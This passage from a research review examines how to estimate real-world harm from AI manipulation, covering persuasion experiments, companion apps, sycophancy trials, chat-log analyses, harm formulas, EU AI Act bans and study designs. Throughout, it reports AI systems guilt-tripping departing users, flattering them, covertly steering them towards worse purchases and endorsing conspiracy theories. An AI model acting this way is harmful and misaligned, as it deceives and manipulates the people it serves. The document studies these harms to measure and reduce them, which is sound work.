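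Chen, Kalla and colleagues also ran experiments showing that acceptance alone reveals little about political risk. In the first, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher explain why he supported lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, or discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. On five-point scales, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, though about a third of participants did not complete the follow-up survey. The second experiment compared a chatbot with real campaign adverts on three policies, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

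Acceptance was about equal, so the methods differed in how easily a campaign could reach voters. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. They still considered traditional methods much easier to use on a large scale. A campaign can buy a million advert views but has no comparable way to get that many people to talk to a chatbot.

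Newer models have become better at persuading people once a conversation has started. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. These were survey experiments, so they don't show that campaigns have found a better way to get voters to talk to a model.

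### Who already has people's attention?

Evidence from real campaigns supports the view that getting people's attention is the main obstacle to persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if the chatbots had changed the minds of those who replied as often as the open conversation in the field experiment did, support among all targeted voters would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points (0.017 × 21).

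Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated adverts in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because the failure of AI-generated adverts shows little about how AI influences people in conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

Unlike a campaign, the company that runs an assistant already has people coming to it with questions, so it could add covert arguments at almost no extra cost. If the field experiment's estimate of 1 percentage point is right and an assistant has 10 million users, about 100,000 of them would change their answer. A campaign paying $100 per persuaded voter would have to spend $10 million to match that. A weak effect on each user could therefore still matter if the company or someone with control over it wanted to influence a close vote.

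An assistant that merely leans towards one side seems less worrying. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly told to argue for a position had a large and statistically significant effect on people's views. Ordinary informational conversations with the same models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Participants had to have the conversation, so low exposure can't explain the lack of a detectable effect.

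### When users raise the subject themselves

The field experiment covered one economic policy, which many users may have had little reason to mention. Someone who asks an assistant to help her choose a vacuum cleaner has raised the subject herself, so she is almost certain to see a manipulative recommendation if the assistant makes one. She may also accept it more readily, because she may have no opinion about which vacuum cleaner is better, whereas the political chatbot argued against views that people already held.

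Other features of the experiment limit how far its result applies. Participants agreed to use a chatbot for a study, and people who know that researchers may be watching could be more guarded than ordinary users, or could save their more personal questions for another assistant. The main results also concern attitudes, so they would not show a change in behavior alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found, for example, that an AI can get people to sign a petition they already agree with.

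The advice experiments by Sabour and colleagues are closer to the shopper's situation, although the researchers supplied the questions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the figures from the journal version, which differ from those in the preprint. The manipulative AIs shifted people towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in purchases and 20 in emotional decisions. Most people still called these AIs helpful, though in the purchase scenarios a larger share, 97.5 percent, said so of the neutral AI.

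An assistant's advice can also change what people do with their money without changing their beliefs much. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI usually advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged.

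The AI in that experiment was not manipulative, and people may have benefited from its advice. But users chose which part of the subject to discuss, and a five-minute conversation still affected their spending. If an assistant with a hidden commercial aim can do the same, the small political effect is a poor guide to the risk for shoppers.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a particular chance to influence people who are trying to leave. Research on these apps shows how hard it is to infer harm from attempts at manipulation, because it takes different evidence to show that a chatbot tried to manipulate users, that it influenced them, and that it harmed them.

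De Freitas and colleagues measured manipulation attempts by checking how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, who exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before leaving. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers classified the final replies.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
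| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 31 percent across all the apps and 37 percent excluding Flourish, a mental wellness app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The farewells were staged on real apps, though the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The chatbots might have replied differently to a user with a long history on the app.

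People can avoid such replies by closing the app without saying goodbye, and most conversations end that way. The researchers found that users said goodbye in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish and 23.2 percent of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the five apps that used manipulation said goodbye equally often, and 37 percent of the replies to those goodbyes were manipulative, they would get a manipulative reply in about 4 to 9 percent of conversations. Someone who had one conversation a day would get 16 to 32 such replies a year.

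This exposure would be uneven, because longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and the rate exceeded 50 percent among highly engaged users. A laboratory study in which everyone says goodbye once would overstate exposure in a typical conversation but greatly understate how many manipulative replies a highly engaged user receives over a year.

The live experiment measured influence, and it found that manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. Even this experiment was not free use, because participants had to talk for 15 minutes before the researchers told them to say goodbye. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

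Staying longer is not necessarily harmful. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, so there is little sign that they benefited. But losing a minute does little harm, and a single session can't show whether many such minutes eventually cut into sleep or time with friends.

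### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied repeated influence by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. For three weeks, everyone with an AI talked to it every other day about a personal matter, such as a relationship or a career decision.

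At the end of the study, people with the flattering AI were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral AI. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers detected no reduction in the time they spent with others.

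This is evidence of influence, and lower satisfaction with other people is arguably a mild harm. But the difference was small and self-reported, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The flattering AI probably raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for those who used the flattering AI.

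The study only weakly supports the idea that short experiments miss effects that build up over time. The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted, so a one-week study might have found most of it. People felt more understood by the AI over the three weeks, but their mood after the conversations and their certainty in their own views did not increase. However, the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues set the schedule, so a commercial assistant that remembers its users and is available at any hour could have a larger effect.

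Free use reduced exposure to political persuasion, but it probably increases exposure to flattery. The political chatbot could persuade people only when its subject came up, whereas an assistant can flatter its user in almost any conversation. People may also return to an assistant because it flatters them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three AIs without labels, 54.6 percent chose to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

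In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment in which nearly 1,000 participants largely chose how much to use a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But because participants influenced their own amount of use, the association may mean that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The experiment also wasn't designed to detect manipulation.

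### Signs of harm in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025 for their paper *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values.

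Disempowerment overlaps with manipulation but is broader. An assistant can contribute to it by agreeing with a user's delusion or by writing all of a user's romantic messages on request. In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the most common pattern was that users sought out the distortion and built on it.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to disempower the user. If that potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the user had been affected, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

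| | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% |

The ratings of potential are closest to a measure of attempts, though the assistant may not have been trying to influence anyone. The signs of distorted beliefs and regretted actions measure harm. Some users, for example, regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed.

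Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never go back to tell it. This is a good argument about missed cases, but the AI raters could also have inflated the figures by flagging harmless conversations. Harm is so rare here that if the model wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 5,000, the errors alone would come to 0.02 percent, about as much as the whole figure for actions against a person's values. The validation is only partly reassuring. Over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a "severe" rating as correct even when the human chose "moderate".

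The study also can't measure the assistant's influence, because it has no comparison group. A person who believes that relatives are spying on him may have believed it before he opened the app, and might have acted on it anyway. To estimate the assistant's effect, researchers would need to know what similar people did with a more sceptical assistant or with none.

The logs are more useful for finding where people are at risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The figure was under 1 percent for conversations about software, which made up around 40 percent of use. The overall average can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher among people who ask for personal advice. The rate also rose with signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI or dependence on it. Laboratory studies often leave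 such people out. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded participants with mental health conditions.

Companies that rely on their users' opinions could easily miss this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The users may not have noticed anything wrong, or they may have wanted an assistant that agreed with them and made their decisions.

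### Do laboratories overstate or understate the risk?

The political field experiment is the only one of these studies that compares an arranged conversation with covert influence over weeks of ordinary use, and the arranged conversation had by far the larger effect. The argument that laboratory studies underestimate harm is less direct, since it relies on the points that exposure accumulates, that researchers exclude vulnerable people, and that harm appears in the logs, though without a comparison group. None of these studies tested the same manipulation in both settings and found it more influential in ordinary use.

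However, the reason for the small political effect suggests that the effect would not be small everywhere. If covert persuasion failed mainly because people seldom talked about the policy, then the laboratory studies overestimated how often users would encounter the arguments, but may have been roughly right about how the arguments affected those who did. Someone who asks for advice about a purchase, or talks to an AI companion every evening, isn't protected by rarely raising the subject.

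News coverage, friends and rival campaigns can also undo some of a chatbot's effect on a voter's opinion over eight weeks. A shopper who buys the worse vacuum cleaner today has no such period to change her mind, except perhaps while she can still return it. When someone confides mainly in an AI, friends who might disagree with it may hear less about the problem. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people were already more likely to feel that they had talked about their situation enough after a single conversation with the flattering AI.

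## How can a study result be turned into an estimate of harm?

Suppose a vignette study finds that false urgency raises the share of people choosing the worse vacuum cleaner by 15 percentage points. That estimate applies only to people exposed to the tactic. To estimate harm, a safety team also needs to know how many users encounter it and how much the worse choice harms them.

The simplest model multiplies six numbers:

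expected harm = conversations × share in which the matter arises × rate of manipulative attempts × change in the probability of acting × probability of a loss × size of the loss

| Term | Where the number could come from | Can a vignette supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The company's usage records | No |
| Share in which the matter arises | A sample of chat logs | No |
| Rate of manipulative attempts | Chat logs, or tests with simulated users | No |
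| Change in the probability of acting | Experiments | Yes, with an error of unknown size |
| Probability of a loss | Following up the people who acted | No |
| Size of the loss | Prices, product tests, medical or financial records | Partly, since people can judge how bad a described loss would be |

Susceptibility is the change in the probability of acting, so it depends on which assistant is used for comparison. The loss must be measured against the same assistant. The woman with the vacuum cleaner loses the difference between what she bought and what she would have bought with the other assistant, which may be small even when the tactic works very well.

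The formula covers only outcome harm. For process harm, the calculation stops after the third term.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An assistant has one million users who each have 100 conversations a year, for a total of 100 million. Users ask for shopping advice in 2 percent of these conversations, or 2 million. The assistant attempts manipulation in 5 percent of those, or 100,000. If manipulation shifts real users' decisions by 15 percentage points, as the vignette study estimated, it changes 15,000 decisions a year.

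In the sycophancy experiments, the live effects were roughly a third to a half as large as those in the first vignette study. If the same ratios held for shopping, which nobody has shown, the estimate would fall to between 5,000 and 7,500 decisions. If 80 percent of these buyers end up with something worth $50 less to them, the total loss would be $200,000 to $300,000 a year, compared with $600,000 without the correction.

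The next table shows the number of changed decisions when the attempt rate is ten times lower or higher.

| Attempt rate | Attempts | Ratio of one third | Ratio of one half | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 500 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |

Correcting the vignette result changes the estimate of harm by a factor of two or three, while each step in the attempt rate changes it by a factor of ten. Suppose the team thinks its susceptibility estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its attempt rate by a factor of ten. If the two errors are unrelated, the estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of about 13. This is less than 30 (3 × 10) because both errors are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction. Measuring susceptibility perfectly would only reduce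 the factor to 10, whereas counting attempts perfectly would reduce it to 3, so this team should read more chat logs before paying for a better experiment.

A team can easily get the attempt rate badly wrong by entering the share of replies that contain manipulative tactics, when the formula requires the share of conversations. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model only a covert goal, 8.8 percent of its replies contained such tactics. If tactics appeared independently in each reply, 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, about four times the per-reply figure. If they clustered in a few conversations, the share would be much lower.

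Teams can also adjust twice for users who never read the manipulative sentence. These users can't accept a message they haven't received, so an effect measured on attentive readers needs a further reduction. An effect measured in ordinary use, such as the covert effect in the political field experiment, may already include that reduction, and so may a calibration ratio based on it.

### Carrying an effect to other people and settings

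Multiplying a study's effect by the number of attempts a company's assistant makes assumes the effect would be the same among the company's users. It rarely will be, but researchers can sometimes adjust for the difference. Suppose a tactic shifts inexperienced shoppers by 30 points and experienced ones by 5. In a study where 20 percent of people are inexperienced, the average effect is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. If 60 percent of the company's users are inexperienced, the expected average effect is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points.

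This adjustment works only if shoppers in the study react like equally experienced shoppers elsewhere. The study must also have measured the features that matter and included everyone the estimate is meant to cover. If researchers excluded people with mental health conditions, reweighting can't show how the tactic affects them.

Some relevant features of participants are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues recruited people for political conversations with a chatbot through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and through adverts on Meta's platforms. The transcripts suggested that the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage with the chatbot than the typical American. Matching the two groups on age and education would not necessarily remove that difference.

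The tactic in the study must also match the one users encounter. A vignette might test one sentence about a midnight deadline, while a deployed assistant could repeat the deadline, drop it when the user objects, or combine it with flattery. The calculation also treats every attempt as equally effective, although a user's tenth encounter with false urgency may affect her less than the first, or more if she has come to trust the assistant. Results from one subject are a poor substitute for results from another. Akbulut and colleagues studied policy, finance and health, and found that results in none of the three were highly predictive of results in the others. They advise testing a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it.

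Even when all this holds, researchers have to decide whether to assume that a tactic adds the same number of percentage points in real use as in the study, or that it multiplies the odds by the same amount. Suppose a tactic raises bad choices in a study from 40 to 55 percent, but only 5 percent of real shoppers would choose badly with a neutral assistant. Adding the same 15 points gives 20 percent. Akbulut and colleagues instead report their effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome between groups. The odds are the share of people who have the outcome divided by the share who don't. In this example, the tactic multiplies the odds of a bad choice by 1.83, which would raise real shoppers' bad choices from 5 to only 8.8 percent. If the tactic is used 100,000 times, the estimate is 15,000 extra bad choices using percentage points and about 3,800 using the odds ratio. A single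 study can't show which assumption is right, so researchers should test the tactic on groups with different starting rates.

### People hidden by the average

An average effect is the share of people a tactic pushed towards a choice minus the share it pushed away. If 25 percent of people choose the worse product with a neutral assistant and 40 percent do with a manipulative one, the simplest explanation is that the tactic pushed 15 in 100 people towards the worse product and none away. Or it might have pushed 20 towards it and annoyed 5 others into choosing the better one. At the extreme, it pushed 40 towards the worse product and 25 away. All three cases produce the same totals, though the last is very unlikely. So the figure of 15,000 changed decisions is a minimum for how many people the tactic pushed into a worse choice.

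The users most affected by a tactic may also receive the most attempts. In another illustration, 5 percent of users receive half of the 100,000 attempts. The tactic shifts their decisions by 20 percentage points and everyone else's by 4. The total is 50,000 × 0.20 + 50,000 × 0.04 = 12,000 changed decisions. A study of randomly chosen users would find an average effect of 4.8 points and predict only 4,800 changed decisions. Companion apps may well have this problem, since their most engaged users say goodbye most often.

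Losses can be just as uneven. In the worked example, the average loss per changed decision was $40. A total loss of $200,000 could mean that 5,000 people lost $40 each or that 50 people lost $4,000 each. The second is a much more serious problem, and it is also more likely when an assistant gives financial advice. A team should therefore report the number of people with severe losses as well as the total, although a sample of a few hundred may contain none of them.

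### Reporting a range when the ratio is unknown

Most manipulative tactics have no matched vignette and live studies, so nobody knows their calibration ratio. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem in predicting how well a persuasive video would work as an unskippable YouTube advert. They asked 17 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how much of the effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. Twelve replied, and their estimates ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

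The researchers used the lowest of twelve guesses, partly because experts tend to be overconfident about predicting persuasion. The video's effect after five weeks was about 5 percentage points, so they assumed 0.05 points in real use. At 5 cents per viewing, that is $100 per persuaded voter. The median guess would give about $7, and the highest less than $2. They estimated $48 to $74 for their chatbot by assuming that the whole survey effect would remain. They acknowledge both assumptions, and a video probably needs a larger reduction because people can look away. Still, the apparent cost advantage of chatbots depends on using the lowest guess for the video and no reduction for the chatbot.

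A range would have shown this. For the shopping assistant, a team could start with the limits set by arithmetic. If 25 percent of people choose the worse product anyway, manipulation can't raise that by more than 75 percentage points, so 100,000 attempts can cause at most 75,000 additional bad choices. At the other end, the tactic might have no effect or even backfire. Narrowing the range requires an assumption, such as that shopping resembles the earlier comparisons, where moving from a vignette or written message to a live conversation multiplied effects by between about a third and 1.5. The estimate would then be 5,000 to 22,500 changed decisions. The upper figure is higher than the vignette's 15,000, so a team that assumed vignettes always exaggerate would miss it.

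Working backwards from the decision can be more useful. If the company would withdraw the feature for causing more than 3,000 bad purchases a year, the ratio only has to exceed 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2 to justify withdrawal. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 0.4 or 0.9 can still agree to withdraw the feature.

### Standing in for later harm

Many harms would appear long after a study ends, so researchers measure an earlier outcome and hope it predicts them. This is safe when the manipulation causes the later harm entirely through that outcome, and the outcome has the same relationship to harm among manipulated people as among everyone else.

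A purchase comes close to meeting these conditions. Most of the woman's loss follows from buying the worse vacuum cleaner, unless she returns it. Extra minutes on a companion app are a much less reliable measure of harm, because a team can't use them to predict loneliness without knowing whether heavy use causes it. A message that makes people feel guilty about leaving could also distress them without keeping them on the app longer, and a study that only timed the conversations wouldn't measure that distress.

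The timing of the measurement should match the timing of the action. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first but only about 5 points five weeks later. The immediate figure would suit a petition that people sign straight after the conversation, but it would be about 2.6 times too high for a vote the following month.

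To check whether a short-term measure predicts later harm, researchers need several experiments that recorded both. They can then see whether the tactics with larger early effects also did more harm. A correlation across people between the measure and the harm is not enough, for the same reason that people's ratings of persuasive messages failed to identify the better message.

Databases of AI incidents can show that a harm has happened, but they can't supply the probability of a loss because they don't count the attempts that led to no harm. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the EU's AI Act, examined an OECD database that listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from news coverage. The database's summaries were so brief that the Commission did not give exact proportions for different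 kinds of incident.

### What the EU AI Act counts as harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, which correspond to particular terms in the calculation. A case must meet all four for the ban to apply.

| Condition | Term it concerns |
|---|---|
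| Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | None |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Manipulative attempts |
| The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Change in the probability of acting |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Probability and size of the loss |

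To distort behaviour materially, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A 15-point change isn't enough to show this, because an honest argument might change as many decisions, and the guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Researchers would also need evidence of how the assistant changed people's minds.

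A regulator doesn't have to prove that the distortion has already happened. Under the guidelines, it can show that the system is capable of causing it, based on scientific knowledge and information about the system's effects in real life. A vignette study could therefore contribute to a case, though it would provide little evidence about real-life effects. A company's own study might also weaken its defence, because part of the legal test is whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is harder to deny if the study predicted it.

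Under the guidelines, regulators normally judge distortion by its likely effect on an average member of the group the system targets. This standard comes from consumer law, where it is not a statistical test, so no particular percentage of people has to change their decision. When manipulation is highly personalised or mainly harms vulnerable people, a regulator can look at specific individuals instead. A small average effect therefore doesn't clear a system that badly affects a few users.

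The harm condition is much harder to meet. *Recital 29* of the Act describes significant harm as sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, including harm that accumulates over time. Under the guidelines, regulators should also consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. Thousands of people losing $50 each on a vacuum cleaner would probably not qualify, even if the total loss were large.

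EU consumer law seems to fit that case better. It bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and it doesn't require significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes below the Act's threshold. They argue that small individual harms can add up across a society, and that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment. For harms the Act covers, such as self-harm or the loss of savings, researchers can randomise only the steps before the harm and must get its probability and size from other sources.

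A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, although under the guidelines exploiting it may fall under the first ban. Their example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. An app that is more engaging falls outside both bans if it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

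It is still uncertain how strictly regulators will apply these conditions. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a year later no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The enforcement rules begin to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's 2026 review, which also reports that member states had too little practical experience to assess how well the bans work.

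## Which study designs would give credible estimates for deployed assistants?

Short laboratory sessions leave out too much of ordinary use to show how much a tactic changes real decisions. The table lists the main designs for studying people over longer periods or in the product itself.

| Design | What it identifies | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks-long trial of a custom assistant | The effect of a chosen behaviour over repeated use | People's history with their own assistant, and how often they would choose to use this one | Any research team with enough money |
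| Randomised change inside a product | The effect of one behaviour on actual users | Events outside the app, unless users also answer surveys | The company |
| Removal of a suspected tactic | What the tactic is doing to current users | Damage already done, and tactics nobody suspects | The company (outsiders can block the whole assistant) |
| Staggered release | The effect of a change the company is making anyway | Effects that appear after everyone has the change | The company, if it randomises the release dates |
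| Conversation logs linked to later surveys | Who meets the tactic and how they fare afterwards | Whether the tactic caused the outcome | The company, or researchers whose participants share their logs |

Trials of a custom assistant can detect how its effects change with repeated use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also grew sadder about conversations ending, and the increase was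 steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-day study would have overestimated their appeal and missed the growing attachment.

A company can randomise inside its own product at a much larger scale, but it may not keep the comparison going for long. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba gave a random share of 5,940 new customer service agents an AI assistant for four weeks, during which the agents handled about 2.56 million chats. It gave the assistant to all agents the day after the test ended, so nobody could compare the two groups for longer. A safety team studying harms that develop slowly would need the company to keep some users on the old version for months.

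Removing a tactic is often better than adding one, because it measures what the current product does without exposing anyone to a new tactic. Outsiders can't usually remove a single tactic, but they can pay people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the shorter one. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

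This design gives a causal estimate for established users without the company's help, but the estimate covers the whole assistant. It can't separate the effect of a manipulative habit from the convenience of not having to ask a friend. Participants also knew how long their break was, which could have influenced their answers. The researchers recruited only people willing to stop using the assistant for $40 a week, and the most dependent users may well have refused.

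In a staggered release, groups of users switch to a new version on different, randomly chosen dates. Suppose a company replaces a flattering model with a less flattering one, and moves a tenth of its users each week for ten weeks. After five weeks, researchers can compare the half who have switched with the half who haven't. Comparing everyone before and after the release would be much less reliable, because a holiday or a news story could change people's behaviour at the same time.

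*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) also lists crossover trials, in which each person gets both versions in a random order. These need fewer people but work badly when effects last. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had taken the longer break from AI were still less lonely two weeks after regaining access. A crossover trial would have counted some of that benefit toward the period with AI.

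Logs linked to surveys are the weakest of these designs for establishing causes, even when they cover a long time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. Statistical corrections can adjust for some of the nonresponse, but they rely on assumptions about the people who didn't respond. If the users whom a chatbot harmed most were the least likely to respond, the survey would underestimate the harm.

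### The same user, in a vignette and in real life

To measure how well a vignette predicts behaviour, researchers need the same users to answer the vignette and encounter the matching tactic in ordinary use. None of the designs above does this alone. The German employer study is the closest existing model, but every employer received the real application first, so the study could not measure whether the application affected their vignette answers.

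Researchers studying AI manipulation could recruit 8,000 people who already use AI assistants for shopping and give them a new one for three months. At the start, participants would fill out a long questionnaire that includes a question about what they expect to buy during that time. One participant might be planning to buy a vacuum cleaner.

A random half of participants answer a vignette in the first week, and the other half answer it at the end of the three-month study, before they learn its purpose. The vignette asks participants to imagine consulting the assistant about vacuum cleaners and shows them its reply. The reply either compares two models neutrally or uses the tactic under study, praising the worse model at length and raising doubts about the better one. Participants then say which model, if either, they would buy within a week.

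In ordinary use, the experiment begins when the woman asks the assistant about vacuum cleaners. The software then randomly chooses a neutral reply or one with the tactic, using the same two models and as much of the same wording as the conversation allows. With her permission, the researchers check her order confirmations a week later to see whether she bought the worse model, the better one or neither. They therefore measure the same outcome in both settings, but in ordinary use she spends her own money.

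Suppose half of the participants ask about the product they had planned to buy. That leaves 2,000 people in each order, and about 1,000 in each group once the software has split them between replies. The researchers would analyse the vignette answers of only the people who later asked, so that both effects describe the same kind of user. They would also have to check that reading the vignette hadn't changed how many people asked. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share choosing the worse model:

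| | Neutral reply | Reply with the tactic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette, before any real encounter | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Ordinary use, before any vignette | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Ordinary use, after the vignette | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

The calibration ratio is 6 / 15 = 0.4. It uses only people's first encounter with the tactic, before the other half of the study could alert them to it or lead them to try to appear consistent. The second encounters show whether the people who gave a worrying answer in the vignette are the ones who later buy the worse model.

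The last row tests for forewarning. If the vignette put people on their guard, the tactic should work less well on those who read the vignette first, as it does here. This is a serious possibility, because Orchinik and Rand found that even a general warning about AI persuasion reduced its effect by nearly half. However, with 1,000 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about seven points or more between the two effects in ordinary use. A drop from 6 to 3 would probably look like chance. A non-significant effect of order is therefore not enough reason to combine the two orders and assume that forewarning made no difference.

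The ratio would also be imprecise. With these numbers, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.7. Four times as many people would narrow it to between 0.27 and 0.54, which might be precise enough for some decisions. Even then, the ratio would apply to only one tactic and one kind of purchase. Testing whether vignettes rank tactics correctly would require repeating the comparison for several tactics.

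Researchers should register the calculation in advance, because otherwise they could choose whichever method gives the ratio they want. They could use percentage points or odds, count purchases within a week or a month, or drop people who spent too little time on the vignette. They also need a rule for vignette effects close to zero. If the vignette effect were 1 point instead of 15, the same real effect would give a ratio of 6, and a slightly negative vignette effect would make the ratio meaningless. Registering the difference between the two effects as a second result avoids this problem, because it doesn't require dividing by the vignette effect.

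The study should contact people again after the first purchase. Three weeks later, the woman could say whether she still has the vacuum cleaner and whether she would choose it again. The follow-up should record both answers because a purchase may last longer than a change of opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that much of a conversation's effect on opinions fades within a month.

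### What should the control group get?

An unmodified AI model is a poor neutral control for a study of flattery because it already tends to flatter people. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI step to remove any validating or affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies, which isolates the effect of affirmation. But companies are unlikely to sell an assistant edited this way, so a team choosing between two real models should compare those as well.

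A group with no AI helps estimate the effect of having an assistant, but not the effect of a tactic. In the same trial, participants without an AI completed only the surveys at the beginning and end. If the other participants had differed from them, the cause could have been the AI or having thought about a personal problem twelve times.

The results of Kirk and colleagues depend heavily on which groups are compared. After a month of conversations with the AI, people who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with a group who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. This second comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence, but it makes direct harm from emotional conversations a less convincing explanation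 for the difference.

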